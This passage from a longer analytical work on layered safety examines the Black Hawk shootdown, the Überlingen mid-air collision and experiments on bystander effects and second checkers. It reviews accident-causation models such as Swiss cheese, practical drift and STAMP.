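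| Rules of engagement | Task force commander, under guidelines from the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Briefings had simplified the rules, and the pilots did not ask for guidance |

The tasking order had a gap because Army trips changed with each day's needs, so the weekly schedule had little detail, and the daily updates came too late for the next day's order. The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The task force commander flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

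The failure of electronic identification shows the risk of settling too quickly on one hole in the defences. Aircraft were meant to send one code outside the zone and another inside it, and the helicopters were sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and that nobody had corrected them. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the wrong code explained why the F-15s got no answer in Mode I. GAO disagreed, accepting an Air Force analysis that, on the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his equipment should have displayed an answer whatever the code. (Leveson and colleagues report this finding for Mode IV, the secure mode, but GAO's finding concerns Mode I.) Nobody has fully explained the missing answers, and the wrong code, though a real weakness, may not have caused them.

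One group's precaution could also fail because another group had not adjusted to it. The helicopters lacked the F-15 fighters' jam-resistant radios, and the task force commander testified that he had been told that keeping the helicopters on the en-route frequency was a safety measure. But the F-15 pilots' orders listed the types of aircraft for which they should switch their radios to ordinary mode, and Black Hawks were not on the list. Even on a shared frequency, the two flights could not have talked unless the F-15 pilots had switched modes.

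Gaps in training weakened the last two layers. The Air Force's pictures of Army helicopters came from the Army, which had taken them from the ground, so they were of little use to a pilot passing overhead. None showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made it look like a Hind. The rules of engagement were deliberately cautious, but some crews knew only a simplified version. In 1993 the Air Force Secretary had written about such missions that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient", a sentence that Eflein quotes at the start of *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*.

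The *Airborne Command Element*, an officer aboard the AWACS who served as the "eyes and ears" of the director of air operations, could also have intervened. Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him and gave him authority to stop it. About a week before the shootdown, he or a colleague in the same post had told F-15 pilots to break off an engagement, and they at first ignored him. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked the officer whether he was a "combat player". The director told the squadron's representative that the command officer's word was final.

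On 14 April the pilots did not call the command officer. He heard them discussing the contact, but testified that he did not think they had committed themselves and had no idea they would act so fast. The accident board's legal adviser said the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. They could therefore have taken his silence as consent while he was waiting for them to ask.

The accident board's official account made the confusion over authority worse. It cited a former commander's testimony that the command officer had no decision-making authority, but GAO found that the officer did have it.

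The pilots also had time to call the command officer before firing. The ground-based mission director told GAO that, given the helicopters' speed, the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone to the south. In Perrow's terms, the situation was loosely coupled until the pilots hurried. The task force commander blamed their haste partly on rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. GAO added, however, that calling the command officer might not have changed the outcome.

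### Between two controllers

In the AWACS crew, an *en-route controller* handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and a second controller, here called the *zone controller*, handled aircraft inside it. When an aircraft entered the zone, the en-route controller was supposed to hand it over to the zone controller, who would then know it was there and could tell everyone else.

The en-route controller kept responsibility for helicopters instead of handing them over to another controller. Black Hawks usually made short trips close to the border, so two handovers per trip probably seemed a waste of effort. On most days this did no harm, since the controller knew their rough location and they were unlikely to meet a fighter.

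On 14 April the helicopters flew much further into the zone. The pilots gave their destination by its code name, Lima, which the en-route controller did not recognise and did not look up. He thought they were still near the border and saw them as a minor flight. The zone controller had never taken over control of them and did not know they were in the zone. Each had an understandable reason to think the helicopters were not his concern. The result was an authority gap, even though the two controllers sat in the same aircraft.

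Accounts differ on which controller answered the F-15s. Leveson and colleagues say the en-route controller confirmed radar returns at that spot, while GAO says the pilots were talking to the zone controller. If the en-route controller answered, the one person who knew about the helicopters failed to connect them with the contact. The zone controller would have needed a colleague's help to make that connection.

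The surveillance section might have closed the gap, but its duties were also in dispute. Its members told investigators that they tracked aircraft south of the 36th parallel and the controllers handled everything to the north. The controllers said that surveillance was responsible for identifying all unknown aircraft, wherever they were. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' account. At one point the surveillance officer noticed the helicopter symbol with no track attached and put an arrow on the display of the *senior director*, who supervised the controllers. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

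It was this crew's first day working together. They had completed one of two required simulator sessions, and in that session some members were missing, the maps were out of date and the list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The task force had foreseen that new crews would need help and sent experienced staff along on their first flight. One of them was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and took a nap.

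### Practical drift and faulty control

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is the best-known explanation of the shootdown. Its central idea is *practical drift*, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the dangerous occasions when all units must act together. On most days the units work separately and the rules seem clumsy, so each unit replaces them with routines that suit its own job. Nothing goes wrong, and the routines become normal. When the units later have to depend on one another, each expects the others to be following the original rules.

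Drift fits much of the case. The F-15 pilots expected an empty zone because the written rule required one, while the helicopter crews relied on their exception to it. Drift also explains the timing. The operation had flown for over 1,000 days and more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, and a weakness present from the start does not by itself explain the delay.

Snook also points to the false sense of security that comes from having many people watching. The AWACS mission commander, the senior director and both controllers all had access to data about friendly aircraft near the contact, and the command officer and the visiting experts were aboard too. Each could assume that someone else would speak up. One accident cannot establish that this is why they kept silent, since inexperience and confusion would also explain it. The experiments on second checkers are a better test.

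Leveson and colleagues used STAMP to ask which safety constraint each level should have enforced and why that constraint failed. One reason was that the controllers' process models were wrong and inconsistent with each other. The F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, the en-route controller believed the helicopters were at the zone's border, and the task force commander believed the AWACS was monitoring the helicopters well. The commander had flown on the helicopters as a passenger and been reassured, and there was no formal audit to correct his belief.

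Their other main answer is poor coordination between the helicopters and the fighters, which had separate chains of command that joined only at the task force commander. After the operation changed in September 1991, the task force abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army centre and the air component without replacing it. No one from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. This fits Faverge's suggestion that trouble at a boundary grows with the distance to the nearest common manager.

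The two accounts overlap a good deal, because Leveson and colleagues also describe local routines that moved away from procedure. They disagree about the missing handover. Leveson and colleagues say Snook attributed it to a faulty computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers, and they reply that the en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Their objection seems right, and it leads to a larger problem for the drift explanation. They found that nobody had written a procedure for handing over helicopters, or for handling them in the zone at all, so the crews had adapted the rules for other aircraft as best they could. There was therefore little written procedure to drift from at the point where the authority gap opened, and making everyone follow the rulebook again would not have closed it.

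STAMP explains this gap better, though the test was easy. Leveson helped to assess her own model on an accident whose outcome everyone knew, and an analyst who looks at enough levels will find inadequate control in almost any accident. The analysis also lists many flaws without estimating which mattered most. Leveson later gave the shootdown a chapter in *Engineering a Safer World*, and it has become a standard case for comparing methods. For example, Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012) used it in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* to review how well such methods work when several systems interact.

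### Where the cheese fits

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the accident much as Reason might have, writing that "a series of safeguards", "some human, some procedural, some technical", had failed. In Reason's model, the misidentification was an active failure and the ground-level photographs were a latent condition. The model also suits many of the repairs, which closed holes in the defences and can be explained without a theory of control. Commanders began making repairs the day after the shootdown, and early measures included adding helicopter flight times to the tasking order, fitting radios that could reach the fighters and painting white stripes on the rotor blades.

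The seven layers were far from independent. The thin schedules, unmatched radios, poor photographs and missing handover procedure all reflected the fact that Army helicopters were not properly part of the air operation. The board's president found that the AWACS controllers and the command officer also viewed the helicopters this way. This is close to a common-cause failure, so multiplying seven small miss rates would have given a falsely low estimate of the risk.

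A stack of slices also does not show that the F-15s were themselves a defence. Their sweep protected coalition aircraft, including helicopters, from Iraqi attack. Once helicopters could enter first without the F-15 pilots knowing, the sweep became a hazard to them. The drawing also has no natural place for the handover. A hole in the radar slice could be labelled "no warning", but the weakness was a gap between two people's duties, and a more diligent en-route controller who still thought the helicopters were at the border might also have given no warning.

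Control over the missiles is even harder to show in a Swiss cheese diagram, which would look the same whether the lead pilot needed the command officer's agreement or could act without it. Leveson and colleagues read the rules as requiring the pilots to wait for the command officer's approval, but the board's president wrote that the lead pilot had acted "within the specified ROE" (rules of engagement). If Leveson and colleagues are right, the attack was an all-must-agree arrangement on paper, but in practice the lead pilot could act without the command officer.

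### Who answered for it

An official familiar with the inquiries told GAO that more than 130 mistakes had contributed to the shootdown. The Air Force considered the conduct of 14 officers and divided their cases between two commands. In one inquiry, which covered the AWACS crew and officers connected with it, investigators took new testimony and observed simulated missions. The other covered the two pilots and five senior officers of the task force. The commander of the pilots' wing ran it, took no testimony and relied on the accident board's report. No disciplinary inquiry compared the pilots' conduct with the controllers'.

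The legal reasoning about both the AWACS crew and the wingman relied on someone else's act. The officer who investigated the crew advised against charges of negligent homicide on the grounds that the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman was charged with negligent homicide. The military judge who examined his case concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered him, and that this relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The Air Force dropped the charges. The lead pilot, who had fired first, was never charged and testified at the wingman's hearing under a grant of immunity.

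It is strange to call the pilots' mistake "unforeseeable", since controllers tell fighter pilots about friendly aircraft precisely because pilots sometimes mistake them for enemies. But the reasoning shows the difficulty investigators face when they look for one person whose act was enough to cause the deaths. Control was spread so widely that almost every act was at most necessary, and each person could point to an earlier or later one.

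Only the senior director was court-martialled. The charge was dereliction of duty, according to GAO, although Leveson and colleagues call it negligent homicide. He argued that his screen had not identified the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him. One officer received a reprimand as formal punishment without trial, nine others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no adverse action. The Army reviewed the conduct of one colonel, and its legal adviser recommended no action.

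The Air Force imposed heavier punishments in August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, when its Chief of Staff announced that seven officers had failed to meet its standards. He barred the two pilots from flying for three years and acted to keep the senior director and both controllers from controlling aircraft for at least as long. The other two officers, both senior commanders, received only letters on their records, although Flight International reported that all seven evaluations were career-ending.

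GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the full edition of the same report, reprints the opinion of the accident board's president. The opinion begins with the task force's failure to give its units clear guidance and does not mention the pilots' duty to call the command officer. GAO thought that a fuller account from the board of that duty, and of the officer's authority to stop the pilots, could have influenced the disciplinary decisions. The report lists no penalty for abolishing the liaison post in 1991.

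## The 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided at about 35,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. An air traffic controller in Zurich had told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later its onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded a climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS commanded a descent. Unlike in the Black Hawk shootdown, where nobody intervened, two safeguards, the controller and TCAS, intervened almost together and gave the passenger jet contradictory instructions.

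The passenger jet, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, 52 of them children, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). The cargo jet, a DHL Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were cruising at 36,000 feet in German airspace controlled by Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company.

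### How TCAS pairs two aircraft

TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) needs no equipment on the ground. A computer in each aircraft sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their distance, direction and height from the replies, and recalculates the time to closest approach every second. At cruising height, it issues a warning ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before closest approach and a command to climb or descend, called a *resolution advisory*, about 35 seconds before. The pilots have to carry out the command by hand. TCAS is designed for them to react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, that rate would change an aircraft's height by about 750 feet, less whatever it loses while reaching that rate.

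When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their first commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The crews don't have to negotiate, but the system relies on both of them to comply. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew got the command to descend.

TCAS equipment had an automatic link for sending advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it, so the controller could learn of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

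### The last minute

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the final minute from both aircraft's recorders, the surviving TCAS computer and the Zurich radio tapes.

| Seconds before the collision | Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warning | TCAS warning |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | Instructor orders a descent | |
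| 36 | Controller finishes speaking | TCAS command to climb, as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS command to descend |
| 32 | Audible alarm sounds, but nobody hears it | Crew discuss the contradiction | Descending |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | Instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | | Descending | TCAS command to descend faster |
| 13 | Controller misses the Boeing's call | Descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
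| 8 | | TCAS command to climb faster | Descending |

By the time the controller spoke, the Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their display for about a minute and a half and probably expected to have to give way. The instructor who commanded the flight ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. When TCAS then issued its command to climb, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that it "says climb". The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had heard no reply, then repeated his instruction, which ended the discussion.

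The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right. It was ahead to their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. However, the BFU concluded that in darkness at that height, neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's altitude and path by eye until it was too late.

The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported the descent as soon as the radio channel was free, 23 seconds after the TCAS command. By then the controller had turned to another aircraft, whose crew called at the same moment. The Tupolev's crew never reported their own advisory. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend and believed the problem was solved. In his process model, the Boeing was still flying level.

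### One controller at two workstations

Skyguide had rostered two controllers for the night. One went to rest at about 21:15 universal time, 20 minutes before the collision. Controllers in Zurich had taken such breaks on quiet nights for years with management's knowledge, and the BFU noted that the practice made night shifts more comfortable. The practice fits Rasmussen's account of drift, although here the pressure came from the staff's preferences rather than a need to save money.

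The remaining controller then had to handle a delayed Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen, on a separate radio frequency. He rolled his chair between two adjacent workstations whose screens were set to different scales. Neither controller had known about the Airbus when the second one left.

Technicians were also rearranging the airspace sectors that night, and their work weakened several defences at once:

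- The radar ran in a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning. This warning normally appears two minutes before aircraft come too close.
- The main telephone lines were off from 21:23. The controller had at first refused to release them but gave way when the departing system manager asked again.
- The backup telephone had a fault. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it, which took up attention he needed for the other two aircraft.

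The instructions for the work did not cover these effects. An extra system manager and a coordinator were present, but nobody had told the controller their roles, and he mistook the coordinator for another technician.

Skyguide had already had an incident with a lone controller in May 2001, when the same man let two aircraft come too close. The BFU regarded this as an isolated error by a competent controller, but saw the same staffing weakness in both cases. Skyguide then added a scale bar to its radar screens to help controllers judge distances, but the fallback mode also removed this bar.

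About 128 seconds before the collision, a conflict alarm went off at the German control centre in Karlsruhe, which was due to take over the Boeing. Its controllers tried to telephone Zurich eleven times, including with a priority button, and heard first an engaged tone and then ringing. Skyguide's manual required that they be told about the work on the telephone lines, but it did not assign the task to anyone, so nobody told them. The main telephone system was working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer the calls that now reached him.

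The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller had to order a normal descent at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft the required 1,000 feet apart. Karlsruhe's alarm came only 25 seconds before that deadline, and its first call 13 seconds before. A warning after the deadline might still have prevented the collision, since the controller's actual instruction would have done so if TCAS had not intervened.

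Karlsruhe's controllers could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast, because a warning would have confused everyone and neither crew may have been listening. That is a reasonable judgement about an improvised message in the last seconds. But for almost a minute and a half, controllers with no authority over the aircraft could see a danger that the responsible controller had not seen.

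### Two safeguards and one pair of controls

In the last 36 seconds the problem was overlapping authority, because the controller and TCAS were both giving instructions about the Tupolev's height. Either set of instructions would have been enough on its own to prevent the collision. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, ran simulations for the BFU that showed the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately.

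| | Boeing descends, as TCAS commands | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller says** | Collision | Safe |
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commands** | Safe | Probably safe |

TCAS worked as its designers intended. The controller's instruction was sensible in itself but came too late to keep the required separation. The two safeguards were supposed to work at different times. A controller keeps aircraft apart minutes ahead, and TCAS takes over in the last half-minute if that fails. The Tupolev's crew would not have received conflicting instructions if the controller had spoken a minute earlier, before TCAS issued its advisory, or if he had said nothing and left them with only the TCAS command to climb.

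The written rules did not settle which instruction pilots should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had warned in a technical annex that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. But its procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left them "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS commands when the two conflicted.

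The Tupolev's manual was no clearer. One passage described lookout and obedience to controllers as the most important protection against collision, while another prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. For onboard devices, the manual gave the ground-proximity warning priority over TCAS. It therefore allowed for conflict between safeguards, but did not deal clearly with a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

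The crew broke the explicit prohibition, and the BFU listed their continued descent as an immediate cause. But they had very little time to weigh the prohibition against the other passage. TCAS was not compulsory in Russia, and the airline had no simulator in which pilots could practise with it. The Boeing's pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and their manual told them never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

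ICAO's rules on handing over responsibility contained another flaw. A controller ceased to be responsible for separating an aircraft from others as soon as it left its assigned course to follow an advisory, but he had to stop giving conflicting instructions only once a pilot had reported the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported their descent about 20 seconds after it began. In that time the controller repeated his order to the Tupolev, unaware that the Boeing's descent had already ended his responsibility, under the rules, for keeping the two aircraft apart.

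### Whether the holes lined up

Reason's model describes the control room in Zurich well. The absence of a colleague who was resting, the missing visual warning and the out-of-service telephones were holes in separate defences, and managers had created or tolerated the conditions behind them. The technical work was a common cause that disabled several defences at once. It also prevented Karlsruhe from helping, even though Karlsruhe was a different organisation with its own radar and a working alarm.

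The Swiss cheese model describes the last half-minute less well. It implies that removing a defence can never make an accident less likely, but at Überlingen, removing either the controller's late instruction or TCAS would probably have saved everyone. The same problem arises with the hospital pump when the nurse and the technician each halve the rate.

The Tupolev crew's descent was dangerous only because the Boeing's crew, following their instructions, were descending too. The weakness lay in the relation between two safeguards, which STPA-Teaming's tables of combined actions show more directly than a row of slices does. The BFU's list of causes can also be read in Reason's terms, with the Tupolev crew's failure to comply as the hole in the TCAS slice and the unclear rules as the latent condition behind it.

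Better staffing and working alarms would have prevented this collision by letting the controller give the instruction earlier, but they would not have settled what a crew should do the next time a late instruction contradicted TCAS.

### Ranking the safeguards

A controller and TCAS had already given a pilot conflicting instructions in Japan, the year before the Überlingen collision. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller noticed two Japan Airlines jets converging near Yaizu and told the wrong one to descend, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reports that the pilot of that aircraft, a Boeing 747, kept descending although TCAS prompted him to climb. The other jet was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. Fullbrook (2002) put the gap between them at 10 metres, though other accounts of the inquiry give larger distances.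 The near miss injured 100 people aboard the 747.

That newspaper report appeared in June 2001, so the danger was public knowledge a year before Überlingen. The Japanese investigators submitted their final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision. They recommended, as Dawn reported, that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's orders. According to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the BFU made a similar recommendation three months later, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003.

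There are good reasons to put TCAS first. It has fresher information than a controller whose screen refreshes every 12 seconds, and it coordinates both aircraft at once, while a controller must speak to each crew in turn. The BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that in practice no pilot has a better basis for it than TCAS provides. A fixed ranking also works when the parties know little about what the others are doing. The Tupolev's crew would not have needed to know what the Boeing was doing, nor the controller to know about the advisory.

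Giving one safeguard priority means that its mistakes also take priority, and each aircraft carried a single TCAS computer with no backup. The ranking is easier to defend because it applies only to vertical manoeuvres in the last seconds before a possible collision. The controller remains in charge of everything else. An operator can also remove an overlap by switching one safeguard off, as Uber did with the factory emergency braking on its test car in Tempe, but this also removes the protection that safeguard provided.

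A ranking also fails if one crew ignores it, which a surprised or badly trained crew may do. The TCAS version in both aircraft could partly address this by reversing its commands during an encounter. Its designers had limited reversals so that frequent changes would not destroy pilots' trust. One condition for a reversal was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended together within 100 feet of each other, so neither computer reversed its command. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw in the reversal logic as a contributory factor at both Yaizu and Überlingen.

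*TCAS II version 7.1* describes a later version that detects when one aircraft is not following its advisory and reverses the command to the other. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would have received a command to climb. Engineers had developed an earlier form of this change before the collision, and EUROCONTROL's simulation for the BFU showed that it would have reversed the command in time to avoid the collision, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed. The reversal protects against one crew disobeying, but the other crew must still trust TCAS enough to follow a command that contradicts the previous one.

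The improvement took a long time to reach aircraft. Flight International reported eight other European cases of the reversal problem in a recent five-year period and said that only chance had prevented a collision in them. Under a European proposal reported by FlightGlobal, airlines would have until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen, to fit the new version to existing aircraft. Changing a rule is much quicker than re-equipping a fleet, which is a practical argument for ranking safeguards even when better equipment is on the way.

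### Managers, insurers and the German state

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter in August 2006. *B752/T154 Skyguide Uberlingen Germany 2002*, a summary of the legal proceedings, lists three air traffic managers among the accused, along with the leader of the maintenance project and the controller who had gone to rest. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller who had been at the screens in 2004. In September 2007 the court in Bülach convicted four of the eight, giving three of them suspended prison sentences and fining the fourth, and acquitted the others. The Swiss convictions included people who had shaped the conditions of the night shift, whereas the Black Hawk inquiries had led to the trial of only a supervisor aboard the radar aircraft.

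Bashkirian Airlines also sued Germany in a court in Konstanz. Germany argued that the Swiss controllers should be liable because they were guiding the aircraft. AviationPros' *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision* reports that the airline wanted $3.3 million and protection from claims by others, such as the victims' families. In July 2006 the court held Germany liable but did not set the amount of damages. According to DW, the court reasoned that the state's task of securing the airspace had "never been effectively transferred to Switzerland" and that the arrangement breached the German constitution.

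The German and Swiss air traffic services had delegated control to Skyguide through letters of agreement, and everyone involved treated Skyguide as being in charge, but the court found that Germany had never validly handed over the power. This authority mismatch at the national level did not cause the collision, since a valid treaty would not have put a second controller at the screens, but it did determine who was liable. A party that delegates control of an action may remain liable for it even when it can no longer see how the other party does the work.

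In 2008 the Konstanz court considered a claim by Skyguide's insurer that the airline shared liability because the Tupolev should have taken evasive action. The court called any error by its pilot "completely insignificant", according to Expatica (2008). Four years earlier, the BFU had listed the crew's continued descent as an immediate cause, but its task was to prevent future accidents, and German law barred it from apportioning blame. Germany's appeal against its own liability was still pending when the court ruled in 2008.

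## Experiments on whether a second checker adds protection

Several people aboard the AWACS aircraft could have warned the F-15 pilots about the helicopters, and Snook suggested that each of them left it to the others. If people generally behave this way, a layer weakens when its owner learns that other layers exist. Psychologists have tested the idea with a staged emergency and inspection tasks.

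### One seizure and up to five listeners

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded student mentioned he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only his microphone was on, so the real student could not know what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

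| Listeners the student believed in, including themselves | Students tested | Reported before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané explained the fall by diffusion of responsibility, which Carlucci and colleagues also listed among their loss scenarios. A lone witness feels all the pressure to act, while members of a group share it, along with any later blame. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they had known about the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. Judging by the figures, they were wrong, so an organisation probably learns little by asking its checkers whether they rely on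 one another.

The victim needed only one person to act, which makes this an any-can-act arrangement. If *P* is the chance that each of *n* listeners helps, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. By the time the microphone cut out, that gives:

- one listener: 85%
- two listeners: 1 − 0.38² = 0.856, or about 86%
- five listeners: 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.844, or about 84%

Four extra listeners therefore added almost nothing to the victim's chance of getting help by that point, and they delayed the help. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, he had about a 50% chance of help from a single listener and none from a group of five. The groups of five are hypothetical, built from individual results, and with 13 students in a condition, one student changes the percentage by about eight points. The students also had no assigned duty to the victim, unlike a nurse at a pump.

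### How far a checker's performance can fall

Suppose that one careful nurse catches 90% of wrong doses. Two equally careful nurses who check independently would catch 99%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only a share *c*, the pair does no better than one careful nurse when

(1 − *c*)² = 0.1, so *c* = 1 − √0.1 = 0.684.

Each nurse's catch rate can therefore fall from 90% of wrong doses to about 68% before the second check stops adding protection. If a tenth of each nurse's misses came from a shared source, as in the beta-factor example, the break-even rate would rise to about 70%.

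If only the second nurse relaxes and the first still catches 90% of errors, the pair cannot do worse than the first nurse alone, however little the second checks. The danger is greater when the first nurse relaxes because a second check will follow. If the first then catches only 80%, the second must catch half of the remaining errors for the pair to reach 90%. If the first catches 70%, the second must catch two-thirds of the rest.

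By the same calculation, a group of Darley and Latané's students would have been as likely to provide help as a lone student if each responded 61% of the time with two listeners, or 32% with five. The actual rates were 62% and 31%. With samples this small, the close match is probably luck, but the results show that people's reactions to one another can cancel the entire benefit of having more people.

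### Checking after a robot

*Social loafing* means putting in less effort because others share the task. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether it occurs when people inspect circuit boards after a robot. Their 42 participants, all students, searched 320 blurred images for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering, moving a small window with the mouse to sharpen one patch at a time. About half worked alone. The others saw red marks that a robot arm had supposedly placed on the defects, and had to correct its results. The experimenters had placed the marks themselves, and the robot did not inspect the boards.

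The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the experimenters left five defects unmarked. People working with the robot found 3.30 of the five on average, against 4.23 for people working alone.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. Cymek and colleagues' test statistic gives a value near that only in a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.067, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but a small study with a borderline result needs repeating. They found no significant difference on their direct measures of effort. Both groups uncovered about the same area, took about the same time and said they had worked hard.

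Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Similarly, pilots have looked at a display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong. The result could also have arisen without loafing. For 240 images, people in the robot group had no unmarked defects to find, while those working alone had 72 defects to find. People often miss things they rarely see, which researchers on baggage screening and mammography call the low-prevalence effect. If that explains the result, a good first layer weakens the second by leaving it little to catch.

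Even so, the person added considerable protection. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, and its human partner would have reduced that to 1.7 on average, assuming the partner left the robot's correct marks in place. A partner as alert as the people working alone would have reduced it to about 0.8, so the loss of attention may have doubled the number of defects the pair missed. The pair would still have missed far fewer than people working alone, who missed about a fifth of all defects, or roughly 19.

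Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags. The participants did as well with a robot or a human partner as they did alone.

### Hiding the first answer

Whether the second checker can see the first one's work may matter more than having a second checker at all. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using images that resembled mammograms. Participants searched for the letter E in visual noise that also contained the letter F. There were nine Es in each quarter of the session.

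In Cymek's first experiment, with 60 people, inspectors believed that they worked in pairs but never saw their partner's marks. Neither member of the pair loafed. With their results combined, pairs detected 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone. Two independent solo inspectors would detect about 64%, so the second checker added all the protection that multiplying the solo miss rates predicts.

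In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from an accurate partner. Cymek had scripted these marks and removed them for the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, and first inspectors may have widened it by working harder because someone would see their marks. In the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone. The combined scores of first and second inspectors were again far higher than the solo scores, at 67% against 36%, but this is weaker evidence of how real pairs behave because the second inspectors were responding to scripted marks.

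Pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone. In the first experiment, pairs wrongly marked an average of 3.0 places in the whole set of images, compared with 1.6 for individuals. This follows from the any-can-act arrangement, in which either inspector alone can raise an alarm that stops a product or recalls a patient.

Other experiments that Cymek reviews found stronger loafing. In a simulated chemical plant, people had to check product quality while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner checked much less than people working alone, though pairs still found more defects. In another study, two people monitoring an automated plant at the same time together checked no more of its decisions than one person did. Two aviation studies found that two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

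People adjust to a partner's weaknesses as well as to their strengths. In a document-checking experiment, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a test of copper components, experimenters told some inspectors that their colleague was very experienced, but the inspectors saw that this colleague caught only 66% of the flaws, and they did not loaf. Some people even work harder to make up for a poor partner (*social compensation*), but only if they can see the partner's mistakes. The nurse at the pump sees the rates that the tool proposes, but not the wrong doses that the model let through and the tool then blocked. The model could therefore deteriorate for months before the nurse noticed.

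These sessions lasted one to two hours, and most of the participants were students with no stake in the product. A tenth of Cymek's images contained a target, whereas breast screening finds about three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. People in a laboratory also assume that someone is watching, so Cymek and colleagues think loafing may be stronger in ordinary work. But a trained nurse who has seen an overdose may be more careful than a student searching for the letter E.

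Distance between the parties probably adds to the problem. The paper *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 140 people in 32 teams that brainstormed through shared software. Diffusion of responsibility partly explained why team size and dispersion affected loafing. The parties controlling the pump are more dispersed than most teams and may never speak to each other.

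### Double checks on hospital wards

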